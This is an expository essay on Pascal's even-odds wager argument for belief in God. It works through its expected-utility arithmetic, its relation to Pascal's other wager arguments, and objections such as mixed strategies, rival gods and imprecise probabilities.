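# Pascal's argument from expectation: the wager with even odds on God

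## How the even-odds argument works

Pascal's argument from expectation is an argument for believing in God that treats belief as a bet. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), the French mathematician and religious writer, sketched it in the *Pensées*, his notes for an unfinished defence of Christianity. In rough outline, the argument is that God's existence is as likely as not, and everybody has to bet on it one way or the other. Someone who bets on God stakes one earthly life and may win an eternity of happiness, so anyone who cares about their own good should bet on God. The argument is also called the even-odds argument because it assumes even chances that God exists. Pascal's note also contains a wager that uses no probabilities and another, which philosophers usually call "Pascal's Wager", that needs only some positive probability that God exists.

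Pascal headed the note "Infinite—nothing". Alan Hájek's *Pascal's Wager*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who described the note as two pieces of paper with handwriting on both sides "going in all directions", full of erasures and afterthoughts. Editors at Port-Royal, the religious community close to Pascal, first printed the *Pensées* in 1670, and later editors have reordered the fragments many times. The note is number 418 in Lafuma's edition and 233 in Brunschvicg's, according to Perrin (2013) in *« Le Pari » mis à l'épreuve par les théories probabilistes*.

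Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal thought reason could not settle the question, and looked instead for a prudential (self-interested) reason to believe. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* describes the argument's conclusion as a recommended action. "Wagering for God" means believing, or taking up a way of life meant to lead to belief. Pascal advises an unbeliever who cannot decide to believe to take holy water and have masses said, as others have done. The idea that belief is the safer course was already old. Hájek's entry lists Plato, Arnobius, Lactantius and Ghazali among its sources, and notes close parallels by Sirmond and Chillingworth from 1637 and 1638. Pascal added an explicit weighing of chances against prizes, which Hacking called "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory".

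### Expected utility, and an interrupted game

Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. The rows are the acts open to a person, the columns are the ways the world might be, and each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the person values that outcome. Suppose the person also has a subjective probability for each column, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. An act's expected utility, or expectation, is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its column. According to the theory, the person should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

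In Hájek's example, a coin bet costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player values every dollar equally.

| | Heads (1/2) | Tails (1/2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | +2 | −1 | +1/2 |
| Do not play | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the player should play. If heads pays only two dollars, the top row becomes +1 and −1, the expectation falls to 0, and either choice is permissible under the theory.

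Pascal did not use this vocabulary. Perrin points out that he never writes "probabilité", only "hasard" or chance, and that he does not single out expectation as a concept. But he did have a method for dividing stakes. Around 1654 the Chevalier de Méré asked him how two players should split the pot if they have to stop a game early. Suppose each has put in 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they stop when one player leads by two rounds to one. If they played one more round, the leader would either win 64 coins or be level, with a fair claim to 32. In the standard case, the players have equal chances in each round, so the leader should get 48.

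Pascal called such a fair division a *parti*. He defined it as a settlement that leaves each player indifferent between taking the assigned share and continuing to play. Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, quotes this definition and argues that nobody can follow the wager without it.

### Two lives and three lives

In "Infinite—nothing", Pascal's imaginary opponent agrees that he must bet but worries that he may be staking too much. Pascal answers with a calculation. Since there is "an equal risk of gain and of loss", he says, a prize of "two lives, instead of one" would make the bet acceptable, and with three lives on offer "you would have to play". He then adds that the real prize is an eternity of life and happiness.

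Let W be the number of lives a winner ends up with. The bettor stakes one life. If God exists the bettor comes out W − 1 lives ahead, and if not, one life behind. Perrin's general formula for a bet is p(N − n) − (1 − p)n, where p is the chance of winning, N the prize and n the stake. With p = 1/2, N = W and n = 1, it becomes

(W − 1)/2 − 1/2 = W/2 − 1.

| Lives to be won (W) | Net result if God exists | Net result if not | Net expectation |
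|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0: either choice is reasonable |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | +1/2: betting is required |
| 100 | +99 | −1 | +49 |
| An eternity | no upper limit | −1 | no upper limit |

These bets work like the two-dollar and three-dollar coin bets, with lives in place of dollars. Hájek treats them as a warm-up, because a person who has to accept the bet for three lives has even more reason to accept it for eternity.

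In Pascal's French, the two lives are the winner's total, not a gain on top of the returned stake. In the text that the Académie de Grenoble (2021) has put online, the prize is "deux vies pour une" (two lives for one), and a little further on Pascal writes of wagering one "pour avoir deux" (in order to have two). If the winner got the stake back and two more lives, the expectation would be 2/2 − 1/2 = +1/2, and two lives would already be enough to oblige a person to wager.

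"Equal risk" translates "pareil hasard", which within the calculation means a probability of one half. Pascal counts *hasards* the way a gambler counts the faces of a die, and he says that players should stake equal amounts when there are as many on one side as on the other. Yamajo, in *Une problématique dans le fragment « Infini rien »*, also reads the phrase as one half, a figure that Pascal later lowers. The arithmetic supports this reading. If the chance of winning is p, staking one life for a prize of two has a net expectation of 2p − 1. This is zero only when p is 1/2, so only then may a bettor either take or leave the bet. A sensible bettor would have to take it at any higher chance and refuse it at any lower one.

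It is less clear whether Pascal himself believed that the probability of God's existence was one half. Thirouin denies that the fragment tries to fix a probability for God's existence; on his reading, Pascal goes through the possible conditions of the problem and favours none of them. But Pascal writes "puisqu'il y a pareil hasard" (*since* there is an equal chance), and he has just compared the question to a coin toss. He also returns to equal chances at the end of the passage, after explaining that the argument can do without them, a lapse that Hájek regrets in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. It seems safest to say that Pascal asserts even odds for the purposes of the exchange, and that the manuscript leaves his own opinion open.

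### The fair price of a bet

Pascal's opponent might object that the stake is certain while the prize is not. Pascal answers that every gambler risks something certain to win something uncertain, and that this is not unreasonable. By his rule, a bet is fair when the ratio of the certain stake to the uncertain gain equals the ratio of the chances of winning to the chances of losing.

Hájek's notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turn that sentence into a formula. Take a bet that pays W with probability p and nothing otherwise, and let f be its fair price, the price at which a player has no reason to prefer playing to not playing. The player gives up f for certain. A win brings a net gain of W − f. Pascal's proportion is then

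f / (W − f) = p / (1 − p).

Multiplying out gives f − fp = pW − fp. The term fp drops from both sides, which leaves

f = pW.

The right-hand side is the bet's expected utility before subtracting the stake, so Pascal's rule and the modern one give the same fair stake. At p = 1/2 the odds are even, so the stake must equal the net gain, and the fair stake is W/2. One life is therefore a fair stake for a chance at two, and one and a half lives for a chance at three. The player stakes only one life in the three-life bet, half a life less than the fair stake, which is the +1/2 in the table.

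Thirouin warns against rewriting Pascal in modern equations and blames the habit for many misreadings. The risk looks small here because every term in the proportion has a counterpart in Pascal's sentence, and his definition of a fair division already describes a point of indifference.

### Why the bet has to be forced

Pascal's opponent first argues that the right course is not to bet, because nobody knows whether God exists. Pascal replies, "It is not optional. You are embarked", in the English version that the course publisher Lumen Learning reproduces.

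The arithmetic doesn't require the bet to be compulsory, since a positive expectation is a reason to take even an optional bet. The compulsion matters because it rules out abstaining as a third option. A person who suspends judgement and lives as before gives up the prize just as a convinced atheist does, so abstaining has no separate value to compare. The Port-Royal editors added a sentence to make this explicit, saying that not to bet that God exists is to bet that he does not.

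Thirouin noticed that Pascal, oddly, tells a man who has to play that he ought to play. His explanation is that Pascal uses "play" in two senses. Everyone is in the game from birth, and to "play" one life against three is to stay in it, which means betting for God. The unbeliever is like a player who leaves the game early and takes his remaining earthly years as a settlement. This reading changes the three-lives case slightly, but not its result. Half a chance at three lives is worth one and a half, so a player who leaves with one has accepted too little. When the prize is infinite, no finite settlement is fair, which is how Thirouin explains Pascal's obscure remark that "cela ôte tout parti" (it rules out any division).

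### What the sums take for granted

The calculation rests on two assumptions that Pascal does not state. The first is that a person who wagers gives up exactly one life, and the second is that value is proportional to the number of lives, so that three lives are worth three times as much as one.

The stake can be smaller or larger than one life. Perrin describes it as the happiness a person loses by renouncing worldly pleasures, which may be much less than a whole life's worth. If wagering means giving up c lives, the expectation is W/2 − c and the break-even prize is 2c. Someone who expects religious observance to take away half of their earthly happiness breaks even at a prize of one life. Pascal would have put the stake even lower, since he tells the unbeliever that he will gain by wagering in this life, and Thirouin reads the full-life stake as a concession to the other side. A person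 who values the present life as much as one and a half future ones breaks even at three, and for that person "you would have to play" is too strong.

The argument depends more on the assumption about value. Suppose value grows as the square root of the number of lives, so that four lives are worth twice as much as one. Declining the bet leaves one life, worth 1. Taking it gives an even chance of W lives or none, worth √W/2. The two are equal when √W = 2, so the break-even prize rises from two lives to four. An even chance at three lives is now worth about 0.87, less than the one life the bettor already has, so the bettor should decline.

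Eternity is still the better bet after this change, because a square root grows without limit. An even chance at a million lives is worth 500, compared with 1 for the life staked. But the bet can fail if the value of extra lives has an upper limit. Suppose n lives are worth n/(n + 1). One life is then worth 1/2, and any finite number of lives is worth less than 1, so an even chance at them is worth less than the life already in hand. Even an eternity valued at the full 1 would only break even. At even odds the prize has to be worth more than twice the stake, and a very long life might not be. Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the objection that a human being might be able to appreciate an infinite reward only finitely. Most people who take heaven seriously would still value it at more than twice as much as an earthly life, but that is a judgement about heaven, not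 a result of the calculation.

Expectation may also be a poor guide to a bet that a person makes only once. *Le pari de Pascal*, a French teching text, describes a family with an after-tax income of 50,000 euros a year that can borrow and stake 500,000 euros for a one-in-a-hundred chance of receiving 101 times the stake. The expected profit is 5,000 euros. A player who could repeat the bet indefinitely on credit might do well, but the family gets one try and will almost certainly face decades of debt. Hájek notes that the usual case for maximizing expectation relies on averages over long runs, and the wager has no long run. Losing is much less likely at even odds, but the bettor still has one chance in two of losing the stake, with no later round in which to win it back.

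### What happens to the unbeliever if God exists

In the sums above, an unbeliever who is wrong only misses the prize. Paul Saka's version, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, adds an infinite punishment. If God exists, belief is worth plus infinity and disbelief minus infinity; if not, both are worth something finite. At a probability of one half, belief then has an expectation of plus infinity and disbelief one of minus infinity. Hájek's account of the even-odds argument includes only the infinite reward, and his full table for the more famous wager gives disbelief an unspecified finite value. Both accounts favour belief, but a doubter would have to accept different assumptions in each. Saka's table would favour belief even if the reward of heaven were modest, because the infinite punishment is enough by itself.

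The textual evidence is mixed on whether unbelievers face an infinite loss if God exists. Pascal names "misère" as one of the two things that human nature shuns. Hacking takes it to mean damnation, and Pascal does speak of hell later on. Pascal is blunter in other fragments of the Académie de Grenoble text, where he writes that death will leave unbelievers eternally "ou anéantis ou malheureux" (annihilated or wretched) and that they risk an eternity of miseries. If an endless happy life has infinite value, an endless wretched one ought to be infinitely bad by the same reckoning. Hájek, however, cites Sobel, who takes the value to be finite, and finds some support for this in Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect, though "less vast" need not mean finite.

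The two-lives case is better evidence than any of these phrases that Pascal's calculation includes no penalty for disbelief. If disbelief carried a penalty of m lives when God exists, refusing the bet would have an expectation of −m/2. The two-life bet has an expectation of 0, so any penalty at all would make it the better choice, and reason would require taking it. But Pascal says only that at two lives "you might still wager", which fits a penalty of zero and nothing higher. He very probably believed in eternal misery, but he left it out of this calculation.

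## How it differs from Pascal's other two arguments

Pascal gives the two-lives calculation in answer to an objection, then almost immediately moves on to a stronger argument. The calculation comes after the wager without probabilities, or superdominance argument, and before the wager that needs only a positive probability, or generalized-expectation argument. All three conclude that a person should wager for God, but they make different assumptions about what the person gives up by wagering and how likely God is to exist.

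### Superdominance

Since reason cannot settle whether God exists, Pascal tells his opponent to look at what each choice could bring: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows the philosopher Edward McClennen in setting the argument out like this:

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | The bettor gains everything | The status quo |
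| Wagering against God | The bettor ends in misery | The status quo |

One act superdominates another when its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best, and in some case it does strictly better. Here the worst result of wagering for God is the status quo, which is also the best result of wagering against. Hájek illustrates this with a magician's coin, which might be fair, biased or two-headed. A correct bet wins a dollar, and anyone who bets on heads gets an extra dollar whatever happens. Heads pays two dollars or one, while tails pays one or nothing. A player can see that heads is the better bet without any idea how the coin will fall.

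Expected utility gives the same ranking. An act's expectation is a weighted average of the values of its outcomes, so it lies between the worst and the best. Wagering for God therefore has an expectation at least as high as the status quo, while wagering against has one no higher than that. If the probability that God exists is zero, the two expectations are equal, so the argument gives a strict atheist no reason to wager for God.

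Pascal's opponent then objects, "Yes, I must wager; but I may perhaps wager too much." If God does not exist, the believer has given up something, such as worldly pleasures. The top right cell becomes "status quo minus c", where c is that loss. This is worse than the cell below it, so superdominance fails however small c is, even if religion takes only an hour a week. Saka's table in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the problem by giving a mistaken believer 250 units of earthly happiness and an atheist 200, because religion is comforting. But Saka accepts that a happy hedonist or a miserable puritan would reverse those figures.

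A table that only ranks outcomes cannot show whether c is too much to give up. That depends on the size of the loss, the size of the possible gain and the chance of each. The even-odds argument specifies all of these. Pascal accepts that wagering means giving up a life, and then shows that an even chance at three lives is worth more.

### Any positive probability

In the generalized-expectation argument, Pascal replaces the even chance with "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". The prize is infinite, and the other three outcomes can have any finite values, which Hájek labels f1, f2 and f3.

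| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

Infinity obeys two rules here. Adding a finite number to it leaves it infinite, and so does multiplying it by any positive number. For any positive p that is not infinitesimal (smaller than every ordinary positive number), the expectations are

wagering for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞

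wagering against God: p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3, which is finite.

Pasternack's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* uses Hacking's name for this argument, "Dominating Expectation". What a person loses by wagering no longer matters, since the argument works even if f1 stands for a lifetime of misery. It also works as well with a one in a billion probability that God exists as with a probability of one half.

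Pascal overstates this argument at one point. He says a person would be right to stake one life to win three even if only one of infinitely many chances were favourable. By his own rule, the fair stake is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, and three lives multiplied by an infinitesimal chance is next to nothing. Hájek takes Pascal's real point to be that the prize is infinite.

| | Superdominance | Even odds | Generalized expectation |
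|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that God exists | None assigned | One half | Any positive, non-infinitesimal probability |
| Prize | Anything better than the status quo | Worth more than twice the stake | Infinite |
| Cost if God does not exist | None | One life | Any finite amount |
| Decision rule | Choose the act whose worst outcome at least equals the other's best | Choose the act with the highest expected utility | The same, with infinite utilities allowed |
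| Whom it fails to reach | Anyone who expects religion to cost something | Anyone who thinks God unlikely, unless the prize is larger | Anyone whose probability is zero or infinitesimal, or who rejects infinite utility |

Scholars disagree about how many arguments the note contains. Hacking found three, and both encyclopedia entries present the same three. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's wager revisited*, also finds at least three and reports that McClennen finds four. In Jordan's version of the even-odds argument, the probability is one half because the evidence for and against God is roughly equal. McClennen's extra argument is for a person who has no idea of the probabilities and so treats the alternatives as equally likely. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the reason for using one half differs.

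Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, count four arguments, three of them dominance arguments, and do not list the even-odds argument separately. One of the dominance arguments comes at the end of Pascal's passage, where he promises the unbeliever that "you will thereby gain in this life". If he is right, even a mistaken believer is better off than any unbeliever, and wagering is the better choice whether or not God exists. Hájek calls this "superduperdominance". The argument answers the worry about wagering too much by denying that the believer loses anything, so it can persuade only people who expect a religious life to make them happier.

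### Whether one half matters

Hájek regards the even-odds argument as a prelude. Half of infinity and a tenth of infinity are both infinite, so an argument with an infinite prize does not depend on the odds being even. In his notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that Pascal saw this but "squanders" the insight by returning to equal risks near the end of the passage. This does not affect the conclusion, because one half is a positive probability, but it makes the argument look narrower than it is.

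Defenders of a finite wager, in which salvation has a very large but finite value, think the probability should matter. Jordan's reason comes from the axioms of decision theory, the conditions on preferences that justify maximizing expected utility. Under one axiom, a person choosing between two gambles with the same two prizes should prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. When the better prize is infinite, both gambles have an infinite expectation and the expectation rule treats them as equal, so the person has to break either the axiom or the rule.

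Hájek and Jackson describe a similar conflict with the axiom of continuity. Suppose a person prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing that this person values at exactly a dollar. But salvation is an infinite prize, so any positive chance of it is worth more than a dollar, while a zero chance is worth less, and no such gamble exists. Hájek has argued elsewhere that rational preferences need not be continuous. Jordan replies to this kind of argument that anyone who abandons the standard axioms needs another reason to maximize expectation, and that long-run averages cannot give one for a bet made only once.

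Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, suggests a finite prize because, he argues, a finite mind may be unable to care infinitely about anything. He notes that clergy complain of how hard it is to get finite sums of money out of people who expect an infinite good. He calls his proposed payoff HUGE, meaning far beyond the ordinary goods of life but still finite. He leaves the person deciding to judge whether it is large enough to outweigh a very small probability.

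With finite values, a general condition replaces Pascal's particular cases. Let g be what a person gains by wagering if God exists, compared with not wagering, and let c be the cost of wagering if God does not exist. Wagering has the higher expectation when

p × g > (1 − p) × c.

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (c + g) > c, and so

p > c / (c + g).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. At p = 1/2, the condition reduces to g > c. In Pascal's game the stake is one life and the gain is W − 1 lives, so the break-even probability is 1/W.

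| Lives to be won (W) | Break-even probability | Net expectation at p = 1/2 | Net expectation at p = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1/3 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 1/10 | +4 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/100 | +49 | +9 |

Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that God exists should refuse to stake one life to win three, and would need a prize of more than ten lives. So Pascal's figure of one half matters when the prize is finite, though it matters less as the prize grows.

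Rota (2016), in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, argues that if a person is rational in giving Christianity a probability of at least one half, then it is rational for that person to commit to a Christian life and irrational not to. In Hájek's summary, Rota compares the outcomes instead of assigning them numbers. Wagering turns out much better than not wagering if God exists, and better, equally good or only slightly worse if God does not exist.

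Those comparisons would support a lower threshold. If the gain is more than nine times the loss, one chance in ten is already enough. But a person can apply a threshold of one half without measuring anything, because at even odds they only have to judge that heaven would be worth more than what they give up by wagering. At one in ten, they would have to be confident that it was worth more than nine times as much, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

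Jordan expects a finite wager to work at probabilities below Rota's threshold. He thinks it should persuade agnostics who find God's existence as likely as not, and also some atheists, namely the upper third of those whose probability is below one half and at least some of the middle third. If he means thirds of the range of probabilities, the bottom third lies below 1/6, and at 1/6 the gain has to be more than five times the cost. Jordan describes the utility of an afterlife as enormous, and on that assumption he is too quick to exclude the remaining atheists. Someone who values heaven at a thousand times the cost of wagering should still wager at one chance in a thousand.

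Even a finite prize can replace an infinite one if it is large enough. Hájek and Jackson point out that the wager's audience is finite, so some member of it gives God the smallest positive probability. Suppose that probability is one in a million. A gain more than 999,999 times as large as the loss if God doesn't exist would then be enough for everyone whose probability is above zero. This shows that the argument doesn't need an infinite prize, but not that anyone values heaven so highly. A defender of the wager can't set the prize's utility, because it depends on how much the sceptic cares about the prize.

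### Tossing a coin over whether to believe

Infinite prizes also cause trouble inside the wager itself. Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), which develops points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, grants Pascal all his premises and argues that his conclusion still does not follow. Suppose an unbeliever tosses a fair coin, wagers for God on heads and wagers against God on tails. The expectation of this plan is

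1/2 × ∞ + 1/2 × (a finite amount) = ∞.

So tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright, and the same is true of wagering only if a die lands on six or a lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call plans like these mixed strategies. Hájek extends the point to ordinary acts. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer still has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. If every act has the same infinite expectation, the theory provides no basis for choosing between them. Hájek and Jackson add that wagering against God outright still has a finite expectation, so Pascal can at least say that it is a mistake.

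In the three-lives game, wagering has a net expectation of 1/2 and not wagering has an expectation of 0. Tossing a coin between them gives

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

Someone who rolls a die and wagers on God only if it lands on six has a 1/12 chance of winning. Anything that makes wagering less likely lowers the expectation, so a person who wants the highest expectation has to wager outright.

The smaller bets avoid this objection because their prize is finite, and the even odds make no difference. If the prize is infinite, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager cuts a one-half chance of it to one quarter, but a quarter of infinity is still infinite. The objection therefore applies to the even-odds argument as soon as Pascal replaces the three lives with an infinitely valuable eternity. This counts against the view that the smaller bets are only preparation for the main argument, since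 they avoid a fault that it has. Hájek finds it ironic that reason can require a wager on a God who offers a large finite reward, but not on one who offers an infinite reward.

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, reply with an example. Two heavens last forever and are equally happy at every moment. One choice gives a person a 0.000001 chance of reaching the first heaven, the other gives a 0.999999 chance of reaching the second, and both otherwise lead to annihilation. The second choice is clearly better, although both have an infinite expectation. They conclude that the objection exposes a structural problem in how decision theory handles infinity and leaves the substance of the wager intact. The example is convincing, but it does not supply a rule for comparing infinite prospects. George Schlesinger proposed that when expectations are infinite, one should choose the act with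 the highest probability of winning the prize. Hájek finds this rule plausible, but Pascal never states it, so it is an extra premise.

Bradley Monton's defence, as Hájek describes it in his encyclopedia entry, is that an unbeliever who tosses tails has the same reason to toss again, so the coin will eventually land heads. Robertson answered with a series of dice that have 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on. Someone who wagers for God only if they roll a one has an even chance of ever doing so, because the chances of failure, 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, multiply to one half.

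Another solution is to give salvation an infinite value that gets smaller when halved. The mathematician John Conway's surreal numbers include infinite numbers that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. One of them, ω, is larger than every whole number, yet ω/2 is smaller than ω. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) show that if salvation is worth ω, wagering outright beats every mixed strategy. A very large finite prize has the same effect and needs no new mathematics. Chen and Rubio prefer surreal numbers because a finite prize can't represent a believer whom no sum of money could tempt to change religion, if every extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last.

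Hájek had already considered both solutions, and he objects that neither fits Pascal's theology. For Pascal, salvation is the best possible thing, and "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". But ω + 1 is larger than ω, and any finite prize can also be improved by adding one. The ordinary ∞ cannot be improved this way, but it does not shrink when halved either, which makes the coin-toss objection possible. Chen and Rubio credit Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, with a model that avoids this trade-off. Franklin replies that a human mind can hardly tell HUGE from HUGE plus one, though it can tell HUGE from half of HUGE. Hájek's objection matters to anyone defending Pascal's own argument, but much less to an unbeliever deciding what to do, since a prize can be worth pursuing without being the best thing conceivable.

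The surreal solution still doesn't require even odds. If there is only one possible God and salvation is worth ω, wagering is the better choice even if the chance that God exists is one in a billion. Probabilities matter again when there are several possible gods. Chen and Rubio imagine a Zeus who rewards only his own followers, an Athena who rewards everyone and an Apollo who rewards only atheists, with infinite punishment for anyone a god doesn't reward. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with 0.1 left for no god, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, with 0.5 for no god, atheism is better, at 0.3ω + 50 against 0.1ω + 50 for following Zeus. Someone choosing among several gods therefore has to weigh the evidence for each, which the infinite prize was supposed to make unnecessary.

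## Does ignorance justify a probability of one half?

Pascal gives only a brief reason for treating God's existence as an even chance. He writes that "Reason can decide nothing here" (in the translation used in Hájek's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry), and he imagines a game at the far end of an infinite distance "where heads or tails will turn up". He seems to mean that if reason favours neither side, both are equally likely. He needs something like this step for the three-lives bet, because staking one life to win three is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above one third.

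### Equal weights

The classical interpretation of probability supports the step from ignorance to one half. It gives every possibility equal weight, so each face of a die gets one sixth. The principle of indifference more carefully limits this rule to cases where no reason favours one possibility over another. The principle is appealing for a coin that nobody has examined, because giving heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.4 would favour heads for no reason. Only one half treats the two sides alike. Morris (1986), in *Pascalian Wagering*, credits the philosopher George Schlesinger with an "impressive defense" of the principle.

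Games of chance suit the principle because people make dice and coins to be symmetrical. Swapping the labels on the two sides of a coin would not change a player's evidence. "God exists" and "God does not exist" are not interchangeable in this way, because the first is a specific claim about what there is and the second covers every other way the world might be.

Hacking called the probability of one half "a monstrous premiss". Hájek uses a lottery ticket with one chance in a million to show that two possibilities need not be equally likely. The ticket will either win or not win, but that doesn't give it an even chance. Hájek also supplies Pascal's best answer, which is that reason can decide something about the lottery. The ticket holder knows roughly how many tickets there are, and Pascal says that we know nothing comparable about God.

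A more serious difficulty is that the principle gives different answers depending on how a person divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "God" and "no God" gives Pascal's God a probability of one half. Suppose instead that Pascal's God is one of three rival gods, at most one of whom exists. With "no god", there are then four possibilities, and each gets one quarter. The probability of Pascal's God has halved and the probability that some god exists has risen to three quarters, although nobody has learned anything. If the person divides the possibilities in two steps, first between a god and no god and then among the three gods, Pascal's God gets one sixth.

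| How the possibilities are divided | Pascal's God | No god | Prize needed to justify staking one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| God, or no God | 1/2 | 1/2 | More than 2 lives |
| Three gods, or none | 1/4 | 1/4 | More than 4 lives |
| A god or none, then three gods | 1/6 | 1/2 | More than 6 lives |

The last column assumes that the rival gods reward only their own followers. The bet for three lives is compulsory under the first division of the possibilities but a mistake under the other two.

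### Rival gods

This is one form of the many-gods objection. In the eighteenth century the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." If reason can't settle whether the Catholic God exists, it presumably can't settle whether other gods do either, and a Muslim could use Pascal's calculation to recommend Islam. J. L. Mackie added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile extended the list to infinitely many gods by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else. If all these gods are equally probable, each has an infinitesimal probability at most. Hájek explains in his notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that even an infinite prize may then not be enough to justify the wager.

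The objection affects finite and infinite prizes differently. If each of three gods has a probability of one quarter and offers three lives to his own followers, following any of them has a net expectation of 3/4 − 1 = −1/4, so it is better to follow none. If each offers an eternity, following any of them is infinitely good, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one. Pasternack illustrates the tie with a god who insists on purple slippers indoors. The objection works only if the gods' demands conflict, because rival gods who all reward the same basic belief do not weaken the argument.

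Defenders of the wager reply that the gods are not equally probable. Jeff Jordan sets aside invented gods because no living tradition supports them. William Lycan and Schlesinger argue that scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and that an absolutely perfect being is a simpler idea than a god with a favourite number. Pasternack doubts that tradition will persuade the unbelievers the wager is meant for, and points out that for centuries tradition also supported the belief that demons spread disease. Simplicity is the better ground, since accepting it requires no sympathy for religion.

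Both replies, however, abandon the even-odds argument's starting point, that reason can decide nothing here. If simplicity can rank one god above another, reason can decide something, and an atheist may answer that a world without gods is simpler still. Anyone who wants to keep the probability of one half must then defend it by weighing the evidence rather than by appealing to ignorance.

### A fair coin, balanced evidence and no evidence

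Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, discusses a case from James M. Joyce with two urns, one full of blue balls and the other full of red ones. A fair coin decides which urn a person gets, and the person doesn't see how it landed. Joyce holds that this person's probability of drawing a blue ball should be exactly one half, even though every ball in the urn is already the same colour. The case shows that a probability of one half can be right for something already settled, as God's existence is. But the person with the urn knows that a fair coin was used, and the obstacle to giving God's existence a probability of one half is that nobody knows of any fair coin that decided it.

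A person may instead have about equally strong evidence on both sides. According to Hájek, Morris, who is sympathetic to Pascal's premise, imagines somebody in this position. Such a person might give the order of nature as much weight as the suffering in it. Here one half is a judgement about the evidence, and a new argument could change it. The probability also doesn't have to be exactly one half. The net expectation of staking one life for three is 3p − 1, so the bet is favourable for anyone who puts the probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, with an expected gain of between 0.2 and 0.8 of a life. This is the best defence of the even-odds argument, and it does not need the principle of indifference.

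Other people may have no evidence at all, a state Morris calls "epistemic nullity". Someone in this state who assigns any probability, even one half, might be pretending to have evidence. Hájek and Jackson contrast a coin known to be fair with a coin about which we know nothing, and connect the second with apophatic theology, which places God beyond human description. Pascal's coin lands on the far side of an "infinite chaos", so it sounds much more like the unknown coin. If so, Pascal supports a probability of one half by describing the situation in which it is hardest to justify.

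### No probability, or a range from 0 to 1

Someone with no evidence about whether God exists could decline to assign a probability. The expectation of wagering is then undefined rather than zero, so it can't be compared with the value of not wagering. This is true even if the prize is infinite, because infinity multiplied by a missing probability is also undefined. The objection doesn't affect Pascal's arguments that use no probabilities, including the superdominance argument.

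The other option is an imprecise probability, a degree of confidence represented by a range of numbers instead of one number. Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the example of whether it will snow in West Lafayette on New Year's Day 2080. Any exact figure would claim more than the evidence supports. If reason really can decide nothing about God, the range might run all the way from 0 to 1. Staking one life for three then has a different net expectation at each point:

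| Probability that God exists | Net expectation of betting | Net expectation of not betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | 0 |

Besides the calculation, the person needs a rule for choosing when expectations are uncertain, and different rules give different answers. Under maximin, which compares the worst expectation of each act, the person should refuse the bet, because 0 is better than −1. Under maximax, which compares the best expectations, the person should bet. A more permissive rule allows any act that is best at some point in the range, so either choice is acceptable. Neiva considers all three rules and does not argue that rationality requires any of them.

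Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, recommends treating such cases as choices under uncertainty about the probabilities. One of his rules is to minimize the largest possible regret. In the three-lives game, this rule favours betting, because a bettor can fall short of the better choice by at most 1, while someone who refuses can fall short by 2. In a note, he also shows that if every probability in the range counts equally, the average expectation equals the expectation at the midpoint, which here is the familiar +1/2. But this only applies the principle of indifference to the probabilities instead of to God's existence, so a person who already rejected the principle has no new reason to accept it.

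A probability range from 0 to 1 also has problems. Rinard compares an urn known to contain only green marbles with a mystery urn. A person should be more confident of drawing green from the first. But if the range for the mystery urn includes 1, then at that value green is just as certain from either urn.

The full range also makes it impossible to learn. Suppose an urn contains either all green marbles or one tenth green marbles, and a person starts with the full range for "all green". After one green draw, a starting probability p becomes

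p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

A starting value of one half rises to about 0.91. But starting values of 0 and 1 don't change, and for every value in between, some lower starting value rises to it. The range therefore remains 0 to 1, with or without its endpoints, even after four billion green marbles in a row.

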